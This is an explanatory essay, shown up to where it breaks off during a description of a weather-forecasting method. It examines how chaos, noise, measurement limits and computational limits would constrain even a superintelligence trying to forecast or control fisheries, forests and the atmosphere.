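# The limits of superior intelligence in managing ecosystems and other chaotic systems

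## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Ecosystem management means keeping a living system, such as a fishery or a forest, in a condition that people want. Managers count what they can, forecast the results of different choices, act, and count again a season or a year later. Some people expect that a sufficiently intelligent machine would do all of this well, and would also restore damaged ecosystems and steer the climate. The question here is what could stop an intelligence far above ours from keeping a fishery, a forest or the weather within chosen bounds.

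The answer depends on what "far above ours" means. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses a strong definition, in which a superintelligence has arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or unlimited computing power, memory and bandwidth, but must still obey the laws of physics. If such a system cannot do something, no less intelligent system can do it either, though a real machine might also fail at many things the idealised one could manage. The definition grants unlimited thinking, but it does not include sonar to observe the fish, patrol boats, or a law against trawling.

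### Laplace's intellect

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse it all. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Heninger and Johnson quote the passage as one reason people assume a superintelligence could excel at anything.

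Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from this intellect. He went on to introduce probability, which he said depends partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge. He thought that a molecule of air moves as lawfully as a planet, and that the only difference is that we know less about the molecule.

One of his examples has three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls, the other two hold only white, and somebody is about to draw a ball from C. A person who knows nothing more should give black a chance of one in three. A person who knows that A holds white balls should say one in two, and a person who knows that both A and B hold white balls can be certain of black. Three equally intelligent people could give these three answers because they know different amounts about the urns.

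### One fish population

The vocabulary of forecasting is easiest to learn on a single stock of fish. Suppose that a lake holds *N*ₜ million fish in year *t*. A simple and widely used equation, the Ricker model, gives the number a year later:

*N*ₜ₊₁ = *N*ₜ · exp[*r*(1 − *N*ₜ/*K*)]

Here *K* is the number of fish the lake can support, and *r* sets how fast the stock grows when there is room. The stock grows when it is below *K* and shrinks when it is above *K*.

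The equation is a *model*, a simplified description of a system that can be run forward in time. The *state* is the full set of quantities that describe the system at one moment. Here it is the single number *N*ₜ, though a fuller model would add the ages of the fish, their food and their predators. The *parameters*, *r* and *K*, are fixed numbers that have to be estimated from past data. *Noise* covers the influences that a model treats as random, such as chance births and deaths. Some influences are treated as random only because nobody has tracked them. *The limits to prediction in ecological systems* (Beckage, Gross and Kauffman, 2011) gives the example of how seeds scatter, which ecologists often model as random because they cannot follow every gust of wind and every animal.

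Running the model forward produces a *forecast*. With *K* = 40, *r* = 1 and a count of 20 million fish, the forecast for next year is about 33 million. If the lake actually held 22 million, the forecast should have been 34.5 million. If the count was correct but *r* was 1.2, it should have been 36.4 million. Either error then carries into the forecast for the year after, along with any error added by noise in the meantime.

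An accurate forecast is not always evidence of a good model. If the lake has held about 33 million fish in each of the last twenty years, anyone could guess next year's number without an equation. Forecasters therefore compare a model with a *baseline forecast*, such as the historical average, and say that the model has skill only if it beats the baseline. In *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series*, Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues compared three ways of forecasting a laboratory population of ciliates, which are single-celled organisms. They used the average of the record, a standard linear method that also uses the order of the counts, and a more flexible non-linear method. The non-linear method did about as well as the linear one, which suggested that the record contained little non-linear structure to exploit.

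The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a forecast stays good enough to be useful. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the time at which average forecast quality, on a chosen measure, drops below the lowest value that still counts as useful. This threshold can come from the people who will use the forecast, or from the performance of a simple baseline. So we can't say how far ahead anyone can forecast a lake until we have chosen the variable, the measure and the threshold.

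Petchey and colleagues tested this on the Ricker model, with *r* set high enough to make it chaotic, so tiny differences in the state grow exponentially. They ran the model once and treated the result as the truth, then ran it again with slightly wrong starting values and treated that as the forecast. The correlation between the two began close to 1 and fell to near zero within 30 generations. It fell sooner when the starting population or the growth rate was less certain. The forecast horizon would have been infinite with no noise or error, but it became very short when they added chance births and deaths to the "true" population, however well the forecaster knew everything else.

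### What a manager needs

*Living Together* (2017), a commentary on human and machine intelligence, divides the task of Laplace's intellect into three problems: understanding the forces of nature (modelling), knowing where everything is (data) and carrying out the analysis (computation).

Predicting the return of Halley's comet, Laplace's favourite success, required a model, data and computation. Newton's laws supplied the model. Sightings from 1531, 1607 and 1682 supplied the data, once Edmond Halley had recognised them as visits by the same comet. Alexis Clairaut supplied the computation, an enormous hand calculation of how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the orbit. The comet came within about a month of his predicted date in April 1759, though nobody could have changed its path.

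A manager therefore needs a fourth thing, the means to act. This might be a catch limit that fishing boats obey, or crews who can thin a forest before a fire. Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, notes that in many real conservation settings the choice of policies is highly constrained, and that adjusting a policy frequently may be costly or impossible.

The four needs are distinct, in that plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another, but they interact. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018) describes methods for setting fishing policy that assume perfect measurements. Fish counts are known to be imperfect, but accounting for the error makes the calculation much harder, and this has held back better methods. Even without better counts, more computation would help the manager choose a catch that allows for the error.

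### Forecasting a system and controlling it

In a fishery that Boettiger simulated, the manager with the best forecasts does not get the best results. A model of five species serves as the real world. Striped bass and cormorants both eat three kinds of river herring, which compete with each other. The manager can count the bass and the cormorants but not the herring, and has to choose a fixed fishing effort at the start. Half of the score depends on conserving cormorants, a quarter on the bass catch, and a quarter on the herring catch.

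The manager can use either of two models. Model A has the food web nearly right, except that it lumps the three herrings into one. Model B leaves out the fact that bass eat herring. Model A gave much better forecasts, and correctly predicted a steady decline. But the fishing plan that looked best according to model A caused that decline and achieved only 38% of the best possible score. The plan derived from model B came close to the maximum, although model B's forecasts were quite inaccurate.

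Boettiger found the same thing in a simpler case with one species, where the manager estimates the stock each year, sets a catch limit, and checks the next year's count against the forecast. The model that forecast better led to overfishing, and every new count seemed to confirm that it was right. A model that forecasts poorly can still produce a good harvest rule, because the rule depends largely on the stock size at which the population grows fastest, and a model can get that size right while getting the growth itself badly wrong. These simulations show that better forecasts do not guarantee better decisions, but Boettiger is explicit that they cannot show how common the problem is in real fisheries.

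Controlling a system can also require less foresight than a long forecast does. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature without forecasting it, by measuring the room, switching the heating on or off, and measuring again. Engineers call this repeated measurement and correction *feedback control*. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay *superintelligence is not omniscience* observes that people deal with weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever weather happens, and that an expert pinball player tries to keep the game in a region where the player can still act. Another reader objects that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. I think both could be right, since even the pinball player has to anticipate the next moment of the ball's path. How far ahead the prediction has to reach remains in dispute.

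### Removing a barrier, shifting it, leaving it alone

In the summer of 2026, the sockeye salmon run in Bristol Bay, Alaska, slightly exceeded the state's pre-season forecast of 44 million fish (Sheldon, 2026, *Bristol Bay comes off decade of historic runs*), although the fish came unusually early. On the Skeena River in British Columbia, forecasters had reportedly projected an average run, but the counts were far lower. Maslin (2026) reported in *Skeena Fisheries Commission concerned over low salmon returns* that four First Nations were well short of what they needed for food and ceremonies. Would a more intelligent forecaster have seen the Skeena shortfall coming? We can't tell from the miss alone, because the model may have been poor, the data may have been thin, or the run may have depended on events that nobody could have foreseen.

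Beckage and colleagues, following the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, distinguish these possibilities with two terms. *Realised predictability* is how well an actual model forecasts a system, and *intrinsic predictability* is how well the best possible model could forecast it. The difference between them is how much the actual model's forecasts could improve.

In discussing the gap, Pennekamp and colleagues distinguish two kinds of population whose records can look equally irregular. One is quite regular but has been measured badly, and the other is irregular in itself but has been measured well. Better measurement would recover a lot of lost information about the first kind and very little about the second.

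The phrase "best possible model" is ambiguous. Petchey and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of the starting state, so any system without noise is perfectly predictable by definition. Beckage and colleagues warn against equating determinism with high intrinsic predictability, and they list chaos among the things that can lower it. Unlike Laplace's intellect, which is given the state of the world, a superintelligence bound by physics has to measure it. The sensible reading for a superintelligence is therefore the best possible model starting from the best measurement that physics allows.

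We can now state exactly how intelligence affects a barrier. For a given variable, measure of quality and threshold, let *h*ᵣ be the forecast horizon of the models now in use and *h*ᵢ the horizon of the best possible model. *h*ᵣ can approach *h*ᵢ but never exceed it. Suppose a manager has to set catches five years ahead, but current models give useful forecasts for only two.

- If *h*ᵢ is eight years, and better thinking alone can raise *h*ᵣ from two years to five, then intelligence *removes* the barrier.
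- If *h*ᵢ is four years, intelligence can at most *shift* the barrier, from two years to four. The manager is better off and still cannot do the job by forecasting.
- If *h*ᵢ is only two years, intelligence *leaves the barrier alone*. The current models are already as good as any model could be.

Barriers can shift in ways other than a longer forecast horizon. A superintelligence might design a cheaper instrument, so that a few buoys could do a count that now takes a fleet of survey ships, though somebody would still have to put the buoys in the water. Or it might meet one need, only for another to become the bottleneck. In Petchey and colleagues' fish example, a better count of the starting population did not lengthen the horizon while the growth rate was very uncertain, but it did once the growth rate was better known.

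In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, borrows a term from economics, the "marginal returns to intelligence", for how much extra intelligence helps with a task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and particle physicists who lack data might not do drastically better if they were superintelligent. But Amodei adds that short-run constraints can loosen later, because intelligence can help to build the bigger particle accelerator. A limit may therefore hold over one fishing season but ease over thirty years, so any claim about it needs to state the period it covers.

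It also needs a stated goal and a stated set of actions the manager can take. The manager in the example needed five years of foresight only because the catches had to stay fixed for five years. If the manager could change them annually, one year of foresight might be enough. *h*ᵢ is also a property of the system as it stands, and a powerful enough manager could rebuild that system. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a forum post, says that anyone who argues from chaos to a limit on what a superintelligence could achieve has to rule out every way of working around a chaotic system and every way of altering it.

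## Why small errors ruin long forecasts of chaotic systems

*Chaos* is bounded behaviour of a deterministic system in which tiny differences in the state grow exponentially. A system is deterministic if a given state always leads to the same later history. A small error in the starting state therefore eventually makes a forecast very wrong, even though the system's rules leave nothing to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that chaotic behaviour is always deterministic, although popular accounts sometimes present chaos as a refutation of determinism.

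Small errors ruin long forecasts of chaotic systems because the errors grow exponentially while the system's values stay within a limited range. An error soon becomes as wide as the range itself, and from then on the forecast is no better than a guess. Without that limit, exponential growth can be harmless. Two savings accounts that open with £100 and £101 and earn the same interest also drift apart exponentially, but the gap stays at about 1% of the balance, so a forecast made from the wrong one is still useful. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) describes the mechanism in a simple form, a rule that stretches a region and folds it back over itself, much as a baker kneads dough. The stretching pulls neighbouring points apart, and the folding keeps them within the region.

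### The horizon formula

The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby states move apart. If a forecaster has the starting state wrong by a small amount δ, then after a time *t* the error has grown to roughly

δ · e^(λ*t*)

Suppose the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting the expression above equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

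*T* ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

*Predictability*, a review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, derives this "predictability time". A system with several variables has several exponents, but the fastest growth soon dominates the rest, so the formula uses the largest exponent. If even the largest is negative, errors shrink and the horizon is infinite.

λ stands outside the logarithm, and the two errors stand inside it. A system whose errors grow half as fast therefore has a horizon twice as long, whereas halving the initial error only adds a fixed amount of time, (ln 2)/λ, however long the horizon already was.

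### A map that doubles its errors

The *logistic map* is one of the simplest chaotic systems. At each step, it replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The number could represent a population as a fraction of some maximum. Here are two runs, one starting from 0.2 and the other from 0.201.

| Step | From 0.200 | From 0.201 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.002 |
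| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.546 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 | 0.273 |

By step 8 the second run is useless as a forecast of the first. The gap shrank between steps 5 and 6 because both values were near 0.5, where the curve 4*x*(1 − *x*) is almost flat. λ is an average, so any particular forecast may do somewhat better or worse than the formula suggests.

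A change of variable gives the average exactly. If *x* = sin²θ, then 4*x*(1 − *x*) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step of the map doubles the angle θ and any error in it. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, and the horizon is the number of doublings that turn δ into Δ.

If errors double at each step and the tolerated error is 0.1, an initial error of 10⁻³ gives a forecast horizon of about 7 steps. An initial error of 10⁻⁶ gives about 17, and 10⁻⁹ gives about 27. Each thousandfold gain in precision adds only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Tolerating twice the error adds only one step.

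Heninger and Johnson describe this as a logarithmic return on precision. A superintelligence could shrink δ by designing better instruments and using their readings better, but λ is a property of the system. Of the barriers described earlier, chaos is therefore one that intelligence can shift, though each further step requires a much larger gain in precision than the last. Whether anyone needs those further steps depends on how fast the errors grow. The orbits of the planets are also chaotic, but errors grow so slowly that astronomers can compute the orbits over tens of millions of years.

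The formula is an idealisation. Boffetta and colleagues point out that mathematicians define the exponent for infinitely small errors over infinitely long times, and that real forecasts have neither. The formula is most misleading for systems such as the atmosphere, where errors grow at different speeds on different scales of motion.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, does the same calculation for a ball that bounces among three round disks on a flat, frictionless table without losing speed. The disks stand in a triangle, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

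Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d*b* apart. Because the disk is round, they strike it at slightly different angles, and the difference d*θ* is at least d*b*/*R*. Each ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so the outgoing paths differ in direction by 2d*θ*. When the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2*L*d*θ* apart, which is at least 2*L*/*R* times the original distance. With Heninger's dimensions, that factor is 5.

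Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if two balls start an atom's width apart, one could hit a disk in the centre while the other misses it. Heninger leaves out errors in the ball's speed and direction, the slope of a real table and its powered bumpers, all of which would make the prediction worse.

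A camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre supports a forecast of only about three bounces, and one that locates it to a thousandth of a millimetre supports about six. Better engineering could therefore still lengthen the forecast before it reaches Heninger's limit of twelve bounces. He sets that limit because he takes the width of an atom to be the finest precision anyone could achieve, and he cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the quantum-mechanical rule that a more exact position means a less exact velocity.

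The uncertainty principle is much less strict for something as heavy as a pinball. If an 80-gram ball crosses the gap at a metre per second, the smallest error quantum mechanics allows is around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. With that error, the horizon formula gives a limit of about 22 bounces instead of 12. So 12 bounces is not a fundamental limit, but Heninger's argument still holds up quite well, because ten million times more precision adds only about ten bounces.

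### The players who avoid the disks

Good players keep a ball going for far longer than this. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flippers, so it seldom goes near the disks. He thinks this supports his case, because players do well where the motion is predictable. He argues that chaos limits their skill everywhere else, since nobody can plan consistently for what they cannot predict.

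Many of the replies to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong dispute that last step. One commenter argues that Heninger has calculated a limit on forecasting a table with no player, but has not shown a limit on anyone's score. Another says that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and stop mainly because they are tired. A reviewer of the essay accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion, arguing that how hard something is to predict is unrelated to how hard it is to control. Others suggest that a superintelligence would install more flippers or steer the ball with a magnet.

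The critics are right about pinball. A caught ball is at rest in a known place, so each catch erases the accumulated error, and the player needs to predict the ball's motion only until the next catch. But "unrelated" is too strong, because the player still has to make that short prediction.

The reply also depends on the player being able to use flippers to keep correcting the ball's path. Heninger's ceiling does apply to someone who can't control the ball after launching it. A manager who releases a new predator on an island is in roughly that position, while one who can adjust a catch limit every month is much closer to the professional player.

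### When measurement is perfect, noise remains

Even if instruments could measure the starting state perfectly, forecasts of a real chaotic system would still fail, because new errors enter after the start. The atoms of the ball and the disks vibrate with heat, and air molecules keep striking the ball from all sides.

If noise moves the state by a small amount ε at every step, the first disturbance has the longest time to grow and soon outweighs the later ones. The horizon is therefore about the same as if the starting error had been ε. In the logistic map, a disturbance of one part in a million per step limits the horizon to about 16 steps, whether the forecaster knows the start to six digits or to sixty. Measuring the start more precisely than ε, the *noise floor*, does not extend the horizon.

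Someone with perfect knowledge of every molecule could in principle calculate the noise from heat, but quantum noise is harder to overcome. In an appendix, Heninger replaces the ball with a wave packet, the quantum description of an object whose position is slightly spread out. The centre of the packet follows the path that ordinary mechanics predicts, while the packet's width grows at the ordinary Lyapunov rate. By his calculations, the packet is several centimetres wide after twelve bounces and covers the whole table after one or two more. The equations then give the probability of finding the ball in each place, and further thought does not reveal where it will be found.

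Errors in the model affect the forecast much as noise does. A slightly wrong growth rate, for example, pushes it off course at every step. Heninger and Johnson also list outside forces that the model ignores and theories that nobody has tested under the conditions in question as sources of error. A superintelligence could reduce all of these errors, but in a fishery, random births and deaths would limit its forecasts long before quantum uncertainty did.

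### When the state and the law are exact, calculation remains

In a world without noise, a forecaster who knew the exact state and exact laws, as Laplace's imagined intellect did, would have only the calculation left to do.

Some chaotic systems take very little computing to forecast, but a long forecast needs a lot of information about the starting state. Each step of the logistic map doubles the angle θ, so after *t* steps the value is sin²(2ᵗθ), and a forecaster can calculate step one million without working through the steps in between. Doing so takes about a million binary digits of θ. Moore observes the same of his stretching and folding rule. Forecasting further ahead takes more information, but using it is trivial, since predicting a digit *t* steps ahead only means looking up a digit *t* places along. A computer that works with the usual sixteen decimal digits loses the true path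 of the logistic map after about 50 steps, and a program that carries more digits can follow it for longer.

Other systems may not allow such a jump. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it will do is, in effect, to follow each of its steps. *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023) traces this to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that nearly all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple carry out equally sophisticated computations. If so, a brain or an AI is no more sophisticated than the system it is trying to predict, and cannot in general work out what that system will do before it does it.

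Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* tests a neural network on a cellular automaton, in which a simple rule determines each new row of coloured cells from the one before. Wolfram gave the network 32 million examples of how such rows evolve and asked it to continue new ones. It did well where the pattern was simple but got the complicated parts only vaguely right. The network was tiny, with about 800,000 parameters, so its failure is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could find.

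Wolfram thinks every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, features that people can predict with little effort, and he expects AI to help find them. He also concedes in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* that his principle "might not be true".

The idea is hard even to state precisely. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) tries defining prediction as reaching a machine's result faster than the machine does, but runs into the problem that speed depends on the machine's design. Checking whether a string of *l* letters reads the same backwards takes on the order of *l*² steps on a simple machine with one memory tape, but only about *l* steps on a machine with two. The speedup comes from the extra tape and requires no new insight into palindromes.

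Irreducibility would rule out shortcuts, but a forecaster does not always need one. A computer that performs a billion steps a second can almost instantly simulate a century of a system that takes one step a day. The difficulty becomes serious for a system like a forest, where tracking every organism would take more computing power than anyone has. Some ecologists have argued that ecosystems are irreducible, but Petchey and colleagues note that little is known about how far this is true of real communities.

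### Questions with no general answer

Moore's 1990 paper concerns a stronger kind of unpredictability, which remains even with unlimited computing power. Its argument uses the *Turing machine*, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether any given program on such a machine will finish or run for ever.

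Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) outlines the proof that no machine can always tell whether a program will stop. Suppose such a machine existed. Someone could alter it to run forever whenever the program it examines would stop, and to stop whenever that program would run forever. Given its own description, the altered machine would stop if it ran forever and run forever if it stopped. This is a contradiction, so the original machine cannot exist. A question like this, which no procedure can answer correctly in every case, is *undecidable*.

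Moore then showed how to build a Turing machine out of a single moving particle. The particle bounces off a finite set of flat and curved mirrors, and its exact position encodes everything on the tape. One kind of curved mirror spreads neighbouring paths apart and another squeezes them together, corresponding to the tape's two directions of movement. The particle reaches a certain region if and only if the program stops, so no general method can determine whether it will get there, even when the starting position is known exactly. Long-run averages of the motion are also impossible to compute.

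This result is a limited threat to a manager because the undecidable question is whether something will *ever* happen. Whether it will happen within fifty years is decidable, because a computer can run the model for fifty simulated years to find out. Moore's particle also needs a position with infinitely many exact digits, which an experimenter cannot get from any real object. The physicist David Wolpert told Quanta Magazine that results like these are profound but ultimately have no implications for humans. Moore disagrees, and other researchers point out that scientists cannot do without infinite idealisations, such as treating an ocean as a continuous fluid. Both positions are compatible with good fifty-year forecasts.

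### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Turing's result is a theorem, so no amount of intelligence will overturn it. Many other supposed limits on computation are conjectures, and one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026. It concerned a type of logic puzzle in which *n* statements can each be true or false, and the solver has to find out whether some combination satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, the worst cases always take exponential time, as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains.

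On 26 October, OpenAI announced a refutation found by one of its models. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the work of an internal Claude model, followed a day later with a proof in the computer-checkable language Lean. The title means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than *n*, so for large enough puzzles the method is faster than one whose running time grows at any fixed exponential rate.

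Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best algorithm still tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a puzzle. The discovery removed a supposed limit on what any algorithm could do, but so far it has made no real forecast faster.

*On the Predictability of Coupled Automata* proves that forecasting certain networks of simple interacting units is "PSPACE-complete", roughly as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Most computer scientists expect such problems to have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it, so a superintelligence might find one. Wolfram's claim that some systems are computationally irreducible is also only partly proven. A theorem from the 1960s shows that no single method can predict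 every Turing machine in far fewer steps than the machine takes, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular lake or forest.

Noise and chaos place a different kind of limit on forecasts. It depends on how small errors can be and how fast they grow, and a faster algorithm doesn't change either of these.

### What stays predictable

Forecasters can still know something about a chaotic system after they lose track of its path. The system settles onto an *attractor*, the set of states it keeps returning to, and in many cases it visits each part of the attractor with a stable frequency.

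From almost any starting value, the long-run share of steps on which the logistic map's value lies below *x* is (2/π) arcsin √*x*. The average value is 0.5, but only 6% of steps fall between 0.45 and 0.55, while about 20% fall below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9. If the value represented a fish stock, a manager could not predict whether the stock would be low thirty years from now, but would know that it would be very low in about one year in five. That is enough to decide how much money a fishing town should keep in reserve.

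When no formula is available, forecasters estimate such frequencies by the Monte Carlo method. They pick many starting states at random, run the model from each and average the results. Rounding errors throw every run off its true path, but *How chaotic is chaos?* explains that the computed path lies close to the true path from some other starting state very nearby. Since almost all starting states give the same frequencies, the rounding errors have little effect on the estimates.

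Even long-run frequencies cannot always be computed. In *Ulam meets Turing*, Rojas and Yampolsky (2025) studied the wider family of maps *ax*(1 − *x*), where *a* is a constant up to 4. They proved that for certain values of *a*, nearly every starting point leads to the same long-run frequencies, but no algorithm can compute those frequencies. Such values are rare, but the problem might be common in more complicated systems.

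Noise makes a system's path harder to forecast, but it can make long-run behaviour easier to compute. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, showed that a small random disturbance makes uncomputable long-run frequencies computable. Moore's particle and the awkward logistic maps depend on infinitely fine details, which noise blurs. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) extends the result to any amount of noise in a broad class of bounded systems. Real ecosystems are noisy, so undecidability is probably the smallest of an ecological forecaster's problems.

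Frequencies can also be hard to predict for a more ordinary reason, which is that the chaos is what Heninger and Johnson call non-stationary or multistable. In *non-stationary* chaos, the frequencies change unpredictably over time. One bad year in five might become one in two, and the past record would give no reliable warning. A change with a known and predictable cause is less serious, because a forecaster with a good model can work out the frequencies for the new conditions.

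A *multistable* system has more than one attractor, and its starting state determines which one it reaches. Suppose that a lake's fish stock can fluctuate either between 20 and 40 million or between 1 and 5 million, and that it stays in whichever range it enters. A rough count of 30 million is enough to tell which range applies, and therefore which long-run frequencies to use. Near the boundary between starting states that lead to the high range and those that lead to the low one, a small counting error can make the forecaster predict a working fishery instead of a failed one, or the reverse. If the boundary is intricate, as it can be in chaotic systems, many starting states lie close to it, and the forecaster needs a very precise count just to predict the long-run average.

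## The two-week limit on weather forecasts and what machine learning did to it

Weather is the best-measured test of whether a better forecaster can predict further ahead, because weather centres issue forecasts every day, check them against what happened and keep the scores. In the past few years, neural networks have also begun to forecast the weather, by learning from past weather instead of solving the equations of air flow. Most of these networks start from the same estimate of today's atmosphere as the older models, so any improvement comes from making better use of the same measurements.

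A common score for these forecasts is the anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast's departures from the average for the date with those of the actual weather. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters usually treat 0.6 as the lowest useful score. They often calculate the score for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up, because a map of that height shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather.

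### Errors that climb from small eddies to large ones

The horizon formula uses a single growth rate for all errors. But the atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts around a building to weather systems thousands of kilometres wide, and the small ones change much faster. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) argued that this produces a stricter limit than ordinary chaos does. An error in the smallest eddies quickly ruins the forecast of those eddies, then spreads to eddies twice as wide, and so on until it reaches the large weather systems.

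A set of slides from ECMWF (2017), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives a short version of the argument. Let *k* be the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies, and let *E*(*k*) be the energy of motion at that wavenumber. These two quantities combine into a time in only one way:

*t*(*k*) = *k*^(−3/2) · *E*(*k*)^(−1/2)

This is assumed to be the time an error takes to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as wide. If the energy is proportional to *k*^(−*p*), then *t*(*k*) is proportional to *k*^((*p*−3)/2). Lorenz used *p* = 5/3, a typical value for turbulence, so each step takes 0.63 times as long as the next step up in size.

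If an error takes three days to spread from eddies 1,000 km wide to eddies 2,000 km wide, then it takes 1.9 days to spread from 500 to 1,000 km, 1.2 days from 250 to 500 km, and so on for smaller eddies. Adding up these times gives the forecast horizon for the 2,000 km eddies.

| Width of the eddies where the error starts | Time until it reaches 2,000 km |
|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 3.0 days |
| 500 km | 4.9 days |
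| 250 km | 6.1 days |
| 125 km | 6.8 days |
| 8 km | 7.9 days |
| As small as you like | 8.1 days |

The total never passes 8.1 days, because the steps shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. In the pinball and logistic map examples, a thousandfold gain in precision always added the same number of bounces or steps. Here, if instruments already captured every eddy down to 8 km, perfect measurement could add only another five hours. The sum stays finite whenever *p* is less than 3. If *p* were exactly 3, every step would take equally long and better measurement would keep adding time, as in ordinary chaos.

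Meteorologists call this the "real butterfly effect". *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* traces it to Lorenz's 1969 paper rather than the better-known 1963 paper that made him a founder of chaos theory. In his 1969 model, cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, storm systems for a few days and the largest motions for a few weeks. Viscosity in real air smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the series of steps does stop, but by then the sum is very close to its limit.

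If Lorenz was right, intelligence can extend forecasts only up to a limit, though that limit may be some way beyond present forecasts. Durran and Weyn (2016) found that Lorenz, in his own paper, had also tried putting the initial error in the largest eddies. An error of the same absolute size degraded the forecast about as much there as in the smallest eddies. Small eddies hold little energy, so getting them completely wrong is equivalent to getting the large ones very slightly wrong. Durran and Weyn conclude that disturbances as small as a butterfly's are irrelevant in practice. As long as forecasters still make modest errors in the large systems, they can forecast further ahead by correcting those errors.

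### Where the two weeks came from

Lorenz (1975) acknowledged that his argument guarantees that atmospheric predictability will eventually decay but does not establish how fast. The rate has to come from models or observations.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early global model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. Because the growth is exponential, halving the initial error would have added another five days. The two-week figure, though often credited to Lorenz, is therefore not the fixed limit that his 1969 paper describes.

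Later estimates are somewhat longer. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that cutting the starting errors of current forecasts to a tenth would extend skilful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. If errors always doubled in five days, a tenfold cut alone would have added more than 16 days, so small errors must grow faster in their models than in Charney's. Falko Judt and Tobias Selz each ran detailed models twice from almost identical starting states and treated one run as the real weather. The difference between the runs stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

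These "twin" experiments measure how predictable the model is, and their results apply to the real atmosphere only if errors grow at the same speed in both. Lorenz's model is even less reliable as a guide to the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim cite recent critics who say that it illustrates the idea well but cannot be used to calculate the limit, because it leaves out friction and the process by which mid-latitude storms draw energy from temperature contrasts. Lorenz later accepted this criticism.

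### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit against real weather. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. Feeding each prediction back in produces a longer forecast. DeepMind trained GraphCast on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a physical model.

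Their method looks for a better starting state by using the weather that came afterwards:

1. Start from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere on a given day and run GraphCast forward two days.
2. Measure the error against what ERA5 shows for those two days.
3. Work backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each starting number would have changed the error.
4. Adjust all the starting numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat up to 100 times.
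5. Lengthen the forecast by three days and go through the same process again.

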